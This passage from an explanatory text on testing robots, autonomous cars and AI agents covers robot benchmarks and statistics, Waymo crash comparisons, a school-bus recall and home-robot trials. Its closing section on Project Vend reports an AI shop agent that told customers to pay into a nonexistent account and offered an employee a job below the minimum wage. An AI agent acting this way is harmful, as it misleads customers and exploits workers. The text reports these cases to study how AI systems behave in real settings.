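Machines do wear in a laboratory, but a test may be too short to show it. If a gripper pad lasts 100,000 grasps and the test consists of 500, the pads stay nearly new throughout. Testers can fit worn parts on purpose if they know which parts will wear.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, paused, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of the three researchers watching considered this a failure and the third a success. They recommend writing detailed success criteria before the first run and having someone who didn't write them apply them, because a fresh reader is more likely to notice gaps. Automated tests often have poor criteria too. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes. In about a quarter of them, the success check required something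 that the robot's instructions left out or contradicted.

Starting positions can matter more than the choice of policy. In a shirt-folding test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that two policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been given more of the easy starts, it would have looked much better than the other. Testers can match positions by laying a saved camera image over the live view and moving the objects until the two line up. *Mulligan* (2026) compares policies from 50 starting states that are spread evenly over the range of possibilities and were not used to collect training data.

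Test conditions can differ even when the positions match. After someone reorganised the laboratory, one of the shirt-folding policies failed all eight new attempts. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from the same four positions, and had never failed from two of them. Something other than the policy had changed, possibly the lighting or the background. An earlier success rate is therefore a poor baseline for a policy tested later.

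*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to compare policies fairly. From each starting position, the operator runs every policy in random order before moving to the next position. Gradual changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affect all the policies about equally. The operator also doesn't know which policy is running, because someone who knew might favour one by placing a carton more conveniently or waiting longer before pressing the stop button.

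A success rate also doesn't show how a robot fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had evaluators fill in a checklist while two robot arms flipped and served a pancake. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake every time and had trouble only lifting it afterwards. Another succeeded in 11 of 17 but hit something in two of them. A developer might rather improve the first policy's lifting than deal with the second's collisions.

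Publishing every run lets outsiders check such judgements. PhAIL, a ranking of policies that move objects between bins, releases synchronised video, sensor data and scores for each run, according to *PhAIL ranks top robotics foundation models on real hardware* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). It reports units moved per hour and the average time between failures or requests for help. These figures are useful to a warehouse manager because a robot that attempts 200 cartons an hour with a 95% success rate needs help every six minutes on average.

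### How much twenty trials can show

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 12 cartons in 20 attempts. Its observed success rate p is 60%, but its true rate could be quite different. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 39% to 78%, so the robot might fail more often than it succeeds or succeed more than three times in four. With 120 successes in 200 trials, the range is 53% to 67%. Ten times as much work makes the interval only about a third as wide.

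Twenty trials per task are enough to show a very large difference in success rates. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm. The model put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals are 76% to 99% and 3% to 30%, so the second task is clearly harder for the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as one between true success rates of 60% and 70%, testers would need about 350 independent trials of each policy.

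Matched starting positions reduce this number, because testers can ignore positions where both policies have the same result. Suppose two policies start from the same 50 positions. Both succeed from 25 and both fail from 10. The first policy alone succeeds from 12, and the second alone from 3. If the policies were equally good, the remaining 15 results would split at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time. Treating the totals of 37 and 28 successes as unrelated samples gives about 6%, which is weaker evidence. *Mulligan* uses this paired method, called McNemar's test. It also notes that its real-robot intervals apply to one training run per policy. Training the same network again might produce a better or worse policy, and more trials of the original policy can't measure that difference.

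Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, is large enough to measure an overall success rate fairly precisely. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, each model attempts 16 two-armed tasks 30 times each. Six robot stations run in parallel and can complete all 480 attempts in a day, and people label the collisions and failed grasps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 valid attempts.

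Random variation between attempts can't explain a gap of 21.6 points over 480 trials. But the two models were tested two months apart, and the reorganised laboratory shows how much can change between sessions. Rerunning the older model alongside the new one would show how much of the gain is due to the model. Results for single tasks are much less certain, because 15 successes in 30 attempts give an interval of 33% to 67%.

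XDOF expects models to master its tasks soon. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the leading policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks in five robot benchmarks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier. Most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, but any fixed set of tasks can soon become too easy to show which of the best policies is better.

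### RoboArena and larger test fleets

In RoboArena, the public ranking that served as a reference for learned simulators, evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks for the same type of robot arm, rather than working from a fixed set (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, states which one did better and explains why. Conditions have to match only within a pair, so laboratories don't need identical tables or lighting.

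A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Equal abilities give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. A computer finds the abilities that best fit all the comparisons. This version assumes the task makes no difference, but a task that both policies fail gives little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of different kinds of task and for each policy's strengths on them.

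Evaluators tested the method on seven policies in 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Each policy's average progress across these attempts determined its place in a reference ranking. The pairwise results matched this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

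The comparison favours RoboArena, because its pairwise results and the reference came from the same tasks and laboratories, and partly from the same attempts. The conventional test used other tasks. Still, the result supports using varied scenes to rank general-purpose policies. RoboArena is less suitable for finding out why a policy fails, because evaluators don't vary one condition at a time. The policies also run on remote servers, which adds a delay. Atreya and colleagues found this delay negligible for objects that stay still, but it could matter for objects on a moving conveyor.

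*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished. If people are more likely to stop when a policy they recognise is losing, the missing results bias the ranking. Hiding the policies' names makes this harder, but a team may still recognise its own policy by the way it moves. The ranking now marks entries with few comparisons, and RoboArena publishes its data so that others can look for this bias. Outside checks are useful because some participants have a stake in the results. The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) notes that Nvidia helped develop the benchmark and had a policy in third place.

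RoboColosseum, a project partnered with the AI company Hugging Face, plans to make more than 100 robots, from arms costing about $150 to humanoids, available in 140 environments (O'Shei 2026, *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*). The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing and publish every attempt, including failures. If each attempt took five minutes, including the reset, that would allow 120,000 attempts, or about 860 per environment. The project has not announced results, and its value for comparing policies will depend on whether it also controls starting positions and hides which policy is running.

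Large fleets also need a way to score attempts with little human labour. armnet lets anyone run a policy 20 times on a real pair of small robot arms, which must press a green button and then a yellow one. The button box records successes automatically, and the buttons spring back for the next attempt. Nobody has to judge the attempts, but the method works only for tasks that a sensor can score and that reset themselves.

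Physical tests sometimes come before simulated ones. Artificial Analysis tested language models on real robot arms in its laboratory in October 2026, a month before its simulated humanoid test. Moving to simulation let it try a more complex robot that could fall over without breaking.

### Scripted tests with dummy targets

On a test track, a programmed platform can pull a soft dummy into a car's path at an exact moment. Suppose a car approaches at 50 kilometres per hour and a child-sized dummy runs out from behind a parked van at 5 kilometres per hour. The dummy comes into view two metres from the point of impact, 1.44 seconds before it gets there, when the car is 20 metres away. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves the system 8 metres, or 0.57 seconds, to detect the dummy and apply the brakes.

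Testers measure the car's speed at impact, or the distance left if it stops in time. They may repeat the run at other speeds, at night or with an adult dummy. Regulators use scripted tests when they approve emergency braking systems, and Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers in Europe, uses them to award points.

A pass certifies that one version of the car met a stated requirement in stated scenarios. It does not give a crash rate, because the test script does not represent how often children run out or what else is happening on the road. Manufacturers can also tune their systems to published scripts before the test. Changing the dummy's clothes, path and timing without notice would help reveal whether a system had learned to avoid people or only to pass the test.

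### A real car in simulated traffic

Augmented-reality testing adds simulated road users to an empty track. The real car measures its position and speed and sends them to a simulator. The simulator places a copy of the car among virtual vehicles, calculates how those vehicles will move next and sends the result back. The car's software responds as if the vehicles were there, and the cycle repeats. If a virtual lorry cuts in and the car brakes too late, the simulator records a crash without anyone getting hurt.

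The tyres, brakes and steering are real, and the virtual traffic can react to the car, unlike a dummy on a fixed path. The way the virtual vehicles enter the system determines what the test shows about perception. Adding them to the planner's list of detected objects skips the cameras. Inserting them into the camera images, as in the mixed-data runs with the toy-sized car, tests more of the system but may add unrealistic edges or shadows. If position data arrive late, the virtual copy lags behind the real car, as in a digital twin.

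Ordinary simulated traffic, like traffic on ordinary roads, would produce few dangerous moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues therefore trained simulated vehicles to challenge the car under test, concentrating the learning on safety-critical moments. They used these vehicles in augmented-reality tests with a real automated car.

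To get a crash rate from such a test, testers have to correct for the extra danger. Suppose a very close cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 lane changes on real roads, but in one of every ten on the track. Each crash after a close cut-in counts as (1/10,000) / (1/10), or 0.001 crashes. If 1,000 lane changes on the track include 100 close cut-ins, and the car crashes in 20 of those and at no other time, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash per 50,000 lane changes. At that rate, it would take about a million lane changes in ordinary traffic to produce 20 crashes.

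The saving depends on knowing which moments are dangerous and how common they are. If close cut-ins are three times as common as the testers assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. A crash in an ordinary lane change would have a weight of about 1.1, so just one would raise the estimate more than fiftyfold. The method therefore gives precise answers only if most crashes happen in the situations the testers expected. It also can't correct for virtual drivers who behave unlike real ones.

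### Fences, limits and remote stops

Real machines need physical containment. A fence around the robot's aisle keeps people out of reach, and a switch on the gate cuts power to the motors when someone opens it. If the testers use a light barrier instead, they have to place it far enough away that the robot's arm stops before anyone can reach the arm. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time, so the barrier must be at least that far beyond the arm's reach.

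Speed limits reduce the energy of an impact, which grows with the square of the speed. An arm and carton with a combined moving mass of ten kilograms carry 5 joules at one metre per second but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. A slow arm can still crush a hand against a shelf, so it needs a force limit as well. *Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes a hobby version that uses software to cut torque and power when a small arm's motors are overloaded. A mechanical clutch that slips under too much force works even if the software crashes.

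These limits also change what the test measures. A robot that stops safely at a quarter of its normal speed may not at full speed, where it needs roughly sixteen times the braking distance. Testers therefore have to raise the limits in steps and repeat the relevant trials at each step.

Vehicles need more space. A geofence is a boundary on a map that triggers a stop when the vehicle crosses it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If its measured position could be wrong by two metres, the geofence has to lie at least 23 metres inside the real edge of the safe area. A false position reading could keep the geofence from triggering, so a track also needs barriers or empty ground beyond the edge.

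A remote stop lets someone halt the machine from a distance. It should also halt the machine when the radio signal is lost, because the operator's button no longer works without it. Human reaction time limits how well a remote stop works. If an operator takes 0.7 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 35 centimetres before it begins to stop.

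RoboArena checks the messages from each new policy, then has a specially trained evaluator run it in a few scenes, ready to intervene. Only policies that pass go to other laboratories. Supervision alone is riskier when people are in the same space as the machine. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* had teams of employees program a robot dog in a warehouse, and at one point the runaway robot almost rammed one of the teams.

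### Familiar sites and prepared people

Developers can fit a robot's policy too closely to a laboratory even if nobody uses the test data for training. They watch a failure, change the policy and return to the same test aisle. After many rounds, they have selected a policy that suits that aisle's floor, lamps and camera angle. Testing at a second site that the developers have never visited gives a better idea of how the robot will cope in a new warehouse.

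Test participants are prepared too. A technician who knows that the arm may fail keeps their hands clear, and a driver hired for a track test expects the other car to do something strange. Testers can hide the timing of an event, but they can't ethically surprise someone with real danger. Dummies can be put in danger, but they move only as programmed.

Such tests are also too small to rule out rare failures. If the robot completes 300 independent encounters with a technician without contact, its contact rate could still be as high as 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. In a warehouse with 500 such encounters a day, that rate would mean five daily contacts with people who were not expecting them.

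## Shadow operation and field trials

To learn about such rare failures, testers have to put the robot in a place they don't control. They usually begin with shadow operation, in which the system receives live data but controls nothing, and then move on to field trials.

### Live data without authority

For a shadow trial of the warehouse robot, testers could mount its camera in an aisle where people pick the boxes. The policy receives each real order and image and chooses a movement. A computer records this choice, but no arm moves. Testers later compare the records with what happened.

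Perception is fairly easy to check this way. If the software locates a box on shelf three, the picker either finds it there or doesn't. Testers can also check predictions. If the software predicts that a forklift will be four metres away in two seconds, they can compare that with its actual position at that time. With several months of records, testers can also detect drift. For example, the share of boxes that the software fails to recognise might rise from 1% to 4% after a supplier changes its packaging.

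The policy's own actions are much harder to judge. If the picker takes a carton from the left and the policy would have taken it from the right, both choices could be right. Nobody finds out whether the carton would have slipped or whether the picker would have stepped back from a moving arm.

Errors also can't build up in shadow operation, because somebody else is in control. Suppose a car's policy always chooses a heading half a degree too far to the right. A human driver keeps the car in its lane, so the records show a constant disagreement of half a degree. If the policy were driving at 10 metres per second and nothing corrected it, the car would be 87 centimetres off course after ten seconds.

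Developers can run part of a system in shadow while another part has some control. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a real car driven by a policy trained in simulation, where two modules set its reward according to how risky each situation looked. On the road, the policy chose a speed and a curve 20 times a second. The modules kept scoring the live sensor data without affecting the car, which let the researchers compare the estimated risk with the car's behaviour. The policy could request up to 35 kilometres per hour, but a safety layer limited the car to 15 in the first tests, so those tests provide little evidence about faster driving.

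In medicine, shadow operation is often called a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* tested a model that predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran the model on 1,052 admissions to its heart services from January to June 2024. The model made each prediction when the patient arrived, and clinicians could not see it. Researchers later compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay. If doctors had seen a prediction of five days and planned the discharge for the fifth day, they could have made the prediction come true.

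The researchers grouped the results by month, with about 175 admissions in each group. If the model were right 80% of the time, chance alone could move a monthly result by about six percentage points in either direction. A trial of this size can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy but not a slow decline of one or two points.

A silent trial also tests things that stored records can't. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, these include whether the necessary data arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make a tool impractical. Hiding the outputs also makes approval easier. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that this allowed hospital governance teams in Britain's National Health Service to approve a trial of an X-ray tool as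 a service evaluation. The results then informed the tool's settings and safety documents.

*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial cannot directly show whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload or speeds up their reports. Those effects depend on how people use the output. A doctor might ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one, and finding out requires showing doctors the warnings.

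### How authority grows

After shadow operation, developers usually give a system more authority in stages:

| Stage | What the system may do | What testers can newly observe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised operation | Act while a person beside it can take over | How objects and people respond to its actions |
| Limited places and hours | Act regularly within a declared area and set of conditions | Ordinary variation over weeks or months |
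| No supervisor on board | Act without anyone ready to take over on the spot | How it copes with its own mistakes |
| Expansion | Act in more places, at more times and in larger numbers | Rare events and unfamiliar conditions |

The stages can overlap, since supervised trials often begin in a limited area. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for controllers that learn by trial and error. After shadow operation, the new controller runs a small part of the real system within fixed limits, which is called a "canary" release. Full release has to wait until engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for restoring the old controller. For the warehouse robot, they might let the new policy work one aisle on weekday mornings and practise restoring the old policy before adding a second aisle.

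BMW's test of a humanoid robot shows how narrow an early field trial can be. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure 02, made by the US company Figure, worked for ten months in a car factory in South Carolina. Its job was to place sheet-metal parts for welding, and it moved more than 90,000 of them in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. To prepare the factory, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the robot would perform at other jobs or in factories without these changes.

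Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, started as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. The service expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, with limited operation, Austin in 2024. Each city has roads and local habits that are new to the cars, so good results in Phoenix are only partial evidence that the cars will do well in San Francisco.

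In medicine, an AI can be given more authority even if it doesn't control a machine. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes tools whose outputs a person reviews before using them from tools that act before staff check them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a randomised trial for AI that helps choose drugs for an irregular heartbeat, after the first small studies with clinicians. Randomly assigning which patients' doctors get the AI's help makes it unlikely that a difference in outcomes comes from a difference between the patients.

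As a trial expands, a single software mistake can affect more cars. If an update contains a mistake about a traffic rule, every car that receives it may break the rule on the same day, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the rule affects only one car. Developers can limit this danger by sending an update to a few cars first and waiting long enough for the relevant situation to occur.

### Failures that a supervisor prevents

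A supervisor makes a trial safer but keeps some of the system's mistakes out of the accident log. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 reaches that would hit someone, and its supervisor stops 95 of them. The log would show only five collisions. If the company removes the supervisor because five looks acceptable, collisions could rise twentyfold.

Testers need to examine each intervention and estimate what would have happened without it. They can load the recorded scene into a simulator and let the system continue, but the answer depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. Some interventions turn out to be unnecessary because the system was about to stop by itself.

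Supervisors get tired and distracted. IIHS warns that monitoring a partly automated car is monotonous, which leads to lapses in attention, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. The problem grows as the system improves, because a supervisor who has to act every ten minutes stays alert more easily than one who has to act once a month. A low accident rate in a supervised trial is evidence about the system and the supervisor together.

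Companies sometimes count disengagements, which are times when the automation hands over control or a supervisor takes it. These counts are a poor way to compare companies because they depend on when supervisors are told to take over. Suppose two companies test identical cars on identical roads. One tells its supervisors to take over whenever they feel unsure, and records 50 disengagements in 10,000 kilometres. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and records two. The second company's disengagement rate is 25 times lower, but its trial is more dangerous.

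Roads also differ in difficulty, and a company can reduce its count of disengagements by avoiding difficult junctions. The count is more useful for tracking one company over time, provided its routes and its instructions to test drivers stay the same. Even then, engineers learn more from the causes of disengagements than from the total.

### How many miles without a death

Removing the supervisor makes the record easier to interpret, but serious accidents are rare. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of a failure, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

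(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A robot that completes 3,000 trips without an accident could still have an accident rate of one in 1,000. Even this estimate assumes that the trips are independent and resemble future use. Three thousand trips down the same empty aisle provide very little evidence about safety in a crowded one.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate was no higher, it would have to drive

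3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the death rate of human drivers.

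Developers also change the software long before they reach such distances. Miles driven by an old version are useful evidence about a new one only if the differences don't matter much, and testers have to argue for this separately. A sensible alternative is to track less severe crashes, which happen often enough to measure, but a car could reduce minor crashes without reducing deaths equally.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

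By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. The evidence is much stronger for more frequent types of crash. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out to roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

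In three cities, Waymo had no serious-injury crash at all, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound for each:

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

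Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in all three cities, but only the first result is strong. In Atlanta, cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. Some crashes may also be missing from the count, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

A fair comparison must count the same kinds of crashes for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo must report even minor contact, while many people never report crashes to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

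The human and Waymo crash rates must also use the same unit. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

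To match where its cars drive, Waymo leaves freeways out of the human crash figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the lack of adjustment could favour either Waymo's cars or human drivers, depending on which do a larger share of their driving then. The cities get little or no snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in it.

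The method comes from the company's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used it to compare 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. A single average would hide the differences between crash types. In Waymo's newer figures, vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 95% less frequent than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 41% less frequent. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and a car can be hit from behind even when it is driven carefully.

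An outside study by IIHS found a smaller overall advantage. IIHS took crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a person would normally report to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own injury figure. But the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

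The study could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Waymo had 89 of the police-reportable crashes, Cruise 50 and Zoox 10, but without the distances these totals don't show which cars are safest.

*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports an objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that Waymo's cars have driven a small distance compared with the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023 alone. This objection is weak against the injury comparison, whose precision depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had, but stronger against claims about conditions the cars have rarely met. Critics also note that robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that empty trips alone are unlikely to explain such a large reduction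 in injuries.

A more serious problem, noted in ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*, is that the human average includes very old cars without modern safety technology. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from new brakes and sensors that a human driver could also have. Comparing Waymo with all drivers shows whether replacing today's average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in the same article, thinks Waymo has driven far enough for an accurate comparison with human crash rates.

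The evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes in these cities is strong. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release, because the figures for this comparison are only available after the cars have driven.

### Stopped school buses

Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus.

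Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions in its filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

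Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified by 6 November 2026 happened after Waymo finished the update. That day, the agency opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

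The update did not end the violations, but these facts do not show how much it helped. NHTSA has not published the total number, and the share of incidents that occurred after the update also depends on how often the cars met school buses. If they met four times as many after the update as before, halving the violation rate would still put two thirds of all incidents in the later period. The lack of citations is encouraging, but someone has to record and report a violation before a citation is issued. The agency has not yet reached a conclusion.

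According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the defect could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. A track test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the defect. To catch it, testers have to keep the scenario running until the bus retracts its stop arm, with traffic behind the car and children who take different amounts of time to cross. They also need to repeat these scenarios after every update, because the first repair may not cover all the causes.

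### A robot in thirty unfamiliar homes

Homes vary even more than streets, and field trials of home robots are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, Figure published results from tests of its humanoid robots in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company rented the homes for the tests, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

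*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary, reproduces the company's criteria and counts. Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold four towels and put them into a basket, or spread a blanket and place two pillows at the head of the bed. There was no partial credit. If a person had to intervene for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure, so interventions could not inflate the success count.

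Figure compared two versions of its system that had the same network design, task training and test conditions. Only one had first been trained on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
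| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports the first total as 9%, but the counts give 8.3%. Either way, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and because the comparison was controlled, the human data is the likely cause. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that the evaluation was blind.

Figure had trained a separate policy for each chore in other places, and it used each policy unchanged in all 30 homes. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the test had not appeared in the training for those chores. The results therefore measure how well the robots do familiar chores in new rooms with new objects, and provide no evidence about chores they have never practised.

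Whole-task scores depend heavily on the task's length. If a robot has the same independent chance of picking up each of 14 toys, a 40% score for the whole room corresponds to about 94% per toy, while a 62% score for four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore be more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, even though its score for tidying is lower. The whole-task score still matters more to the owner, because a person has to finish the job when the robot fails.

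Several attempts in one home are also weaker evidence than the same number in different homes. Treating all 140 tidying attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of 32% to 48%. If every attempt in a home had the same result, the test would effectively have only 30 trials, and the interval would be about 25% to 58%. The correct width is probably somewhere between the two.

The trial provides much less evidence about safety around a family. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the beds, and the total of 183 failures combines cases where the robot ran out of time with cases where somebody had to stop it. A household would want to know how often each happened, and what the robot does when a child grabs the towel. Salvador notes that Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Figure's competitor 1X plans to offer owners remote help from a person when its home robot meets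 an unfamiliar task, so a count of finished chores would also need to separate those the robot finished alone from those done with human help.

### A real shop and a simulated one

A software agent can have physical consequences without a body if people carry out its decisions. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already simulated nearly the same job in Vending-Bench, and they wanted to see how the simulated results carried over to the physical world.

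Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. It chose the products, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the fridge. The customers, goods and money were real, but the model's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the role of the wholesaler without telling the model.

The shop lost money, largely because of how the agent dealt with people. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent sold them for less than it had paid. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers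 to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Results looked better in simulation. IntuitionLabs reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars on average in Vending-Bench, compared with $844 for a human baseline. The gap between the simulated and office shop results doesn't measure the simulator's error, because the simulated models included Gemini and Grok 4 and the two businesses differed. Still, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*) that models "behave very differently in real life compared to in simulation".

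The second phase used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including records of customers and of what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up under the same title, reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks that making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request helped. It also added a second agent as a manager, and discounts then fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so counting only discounts would have exaggerated the improvement. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

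The agents still handled unusual requests badly. Both were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage.

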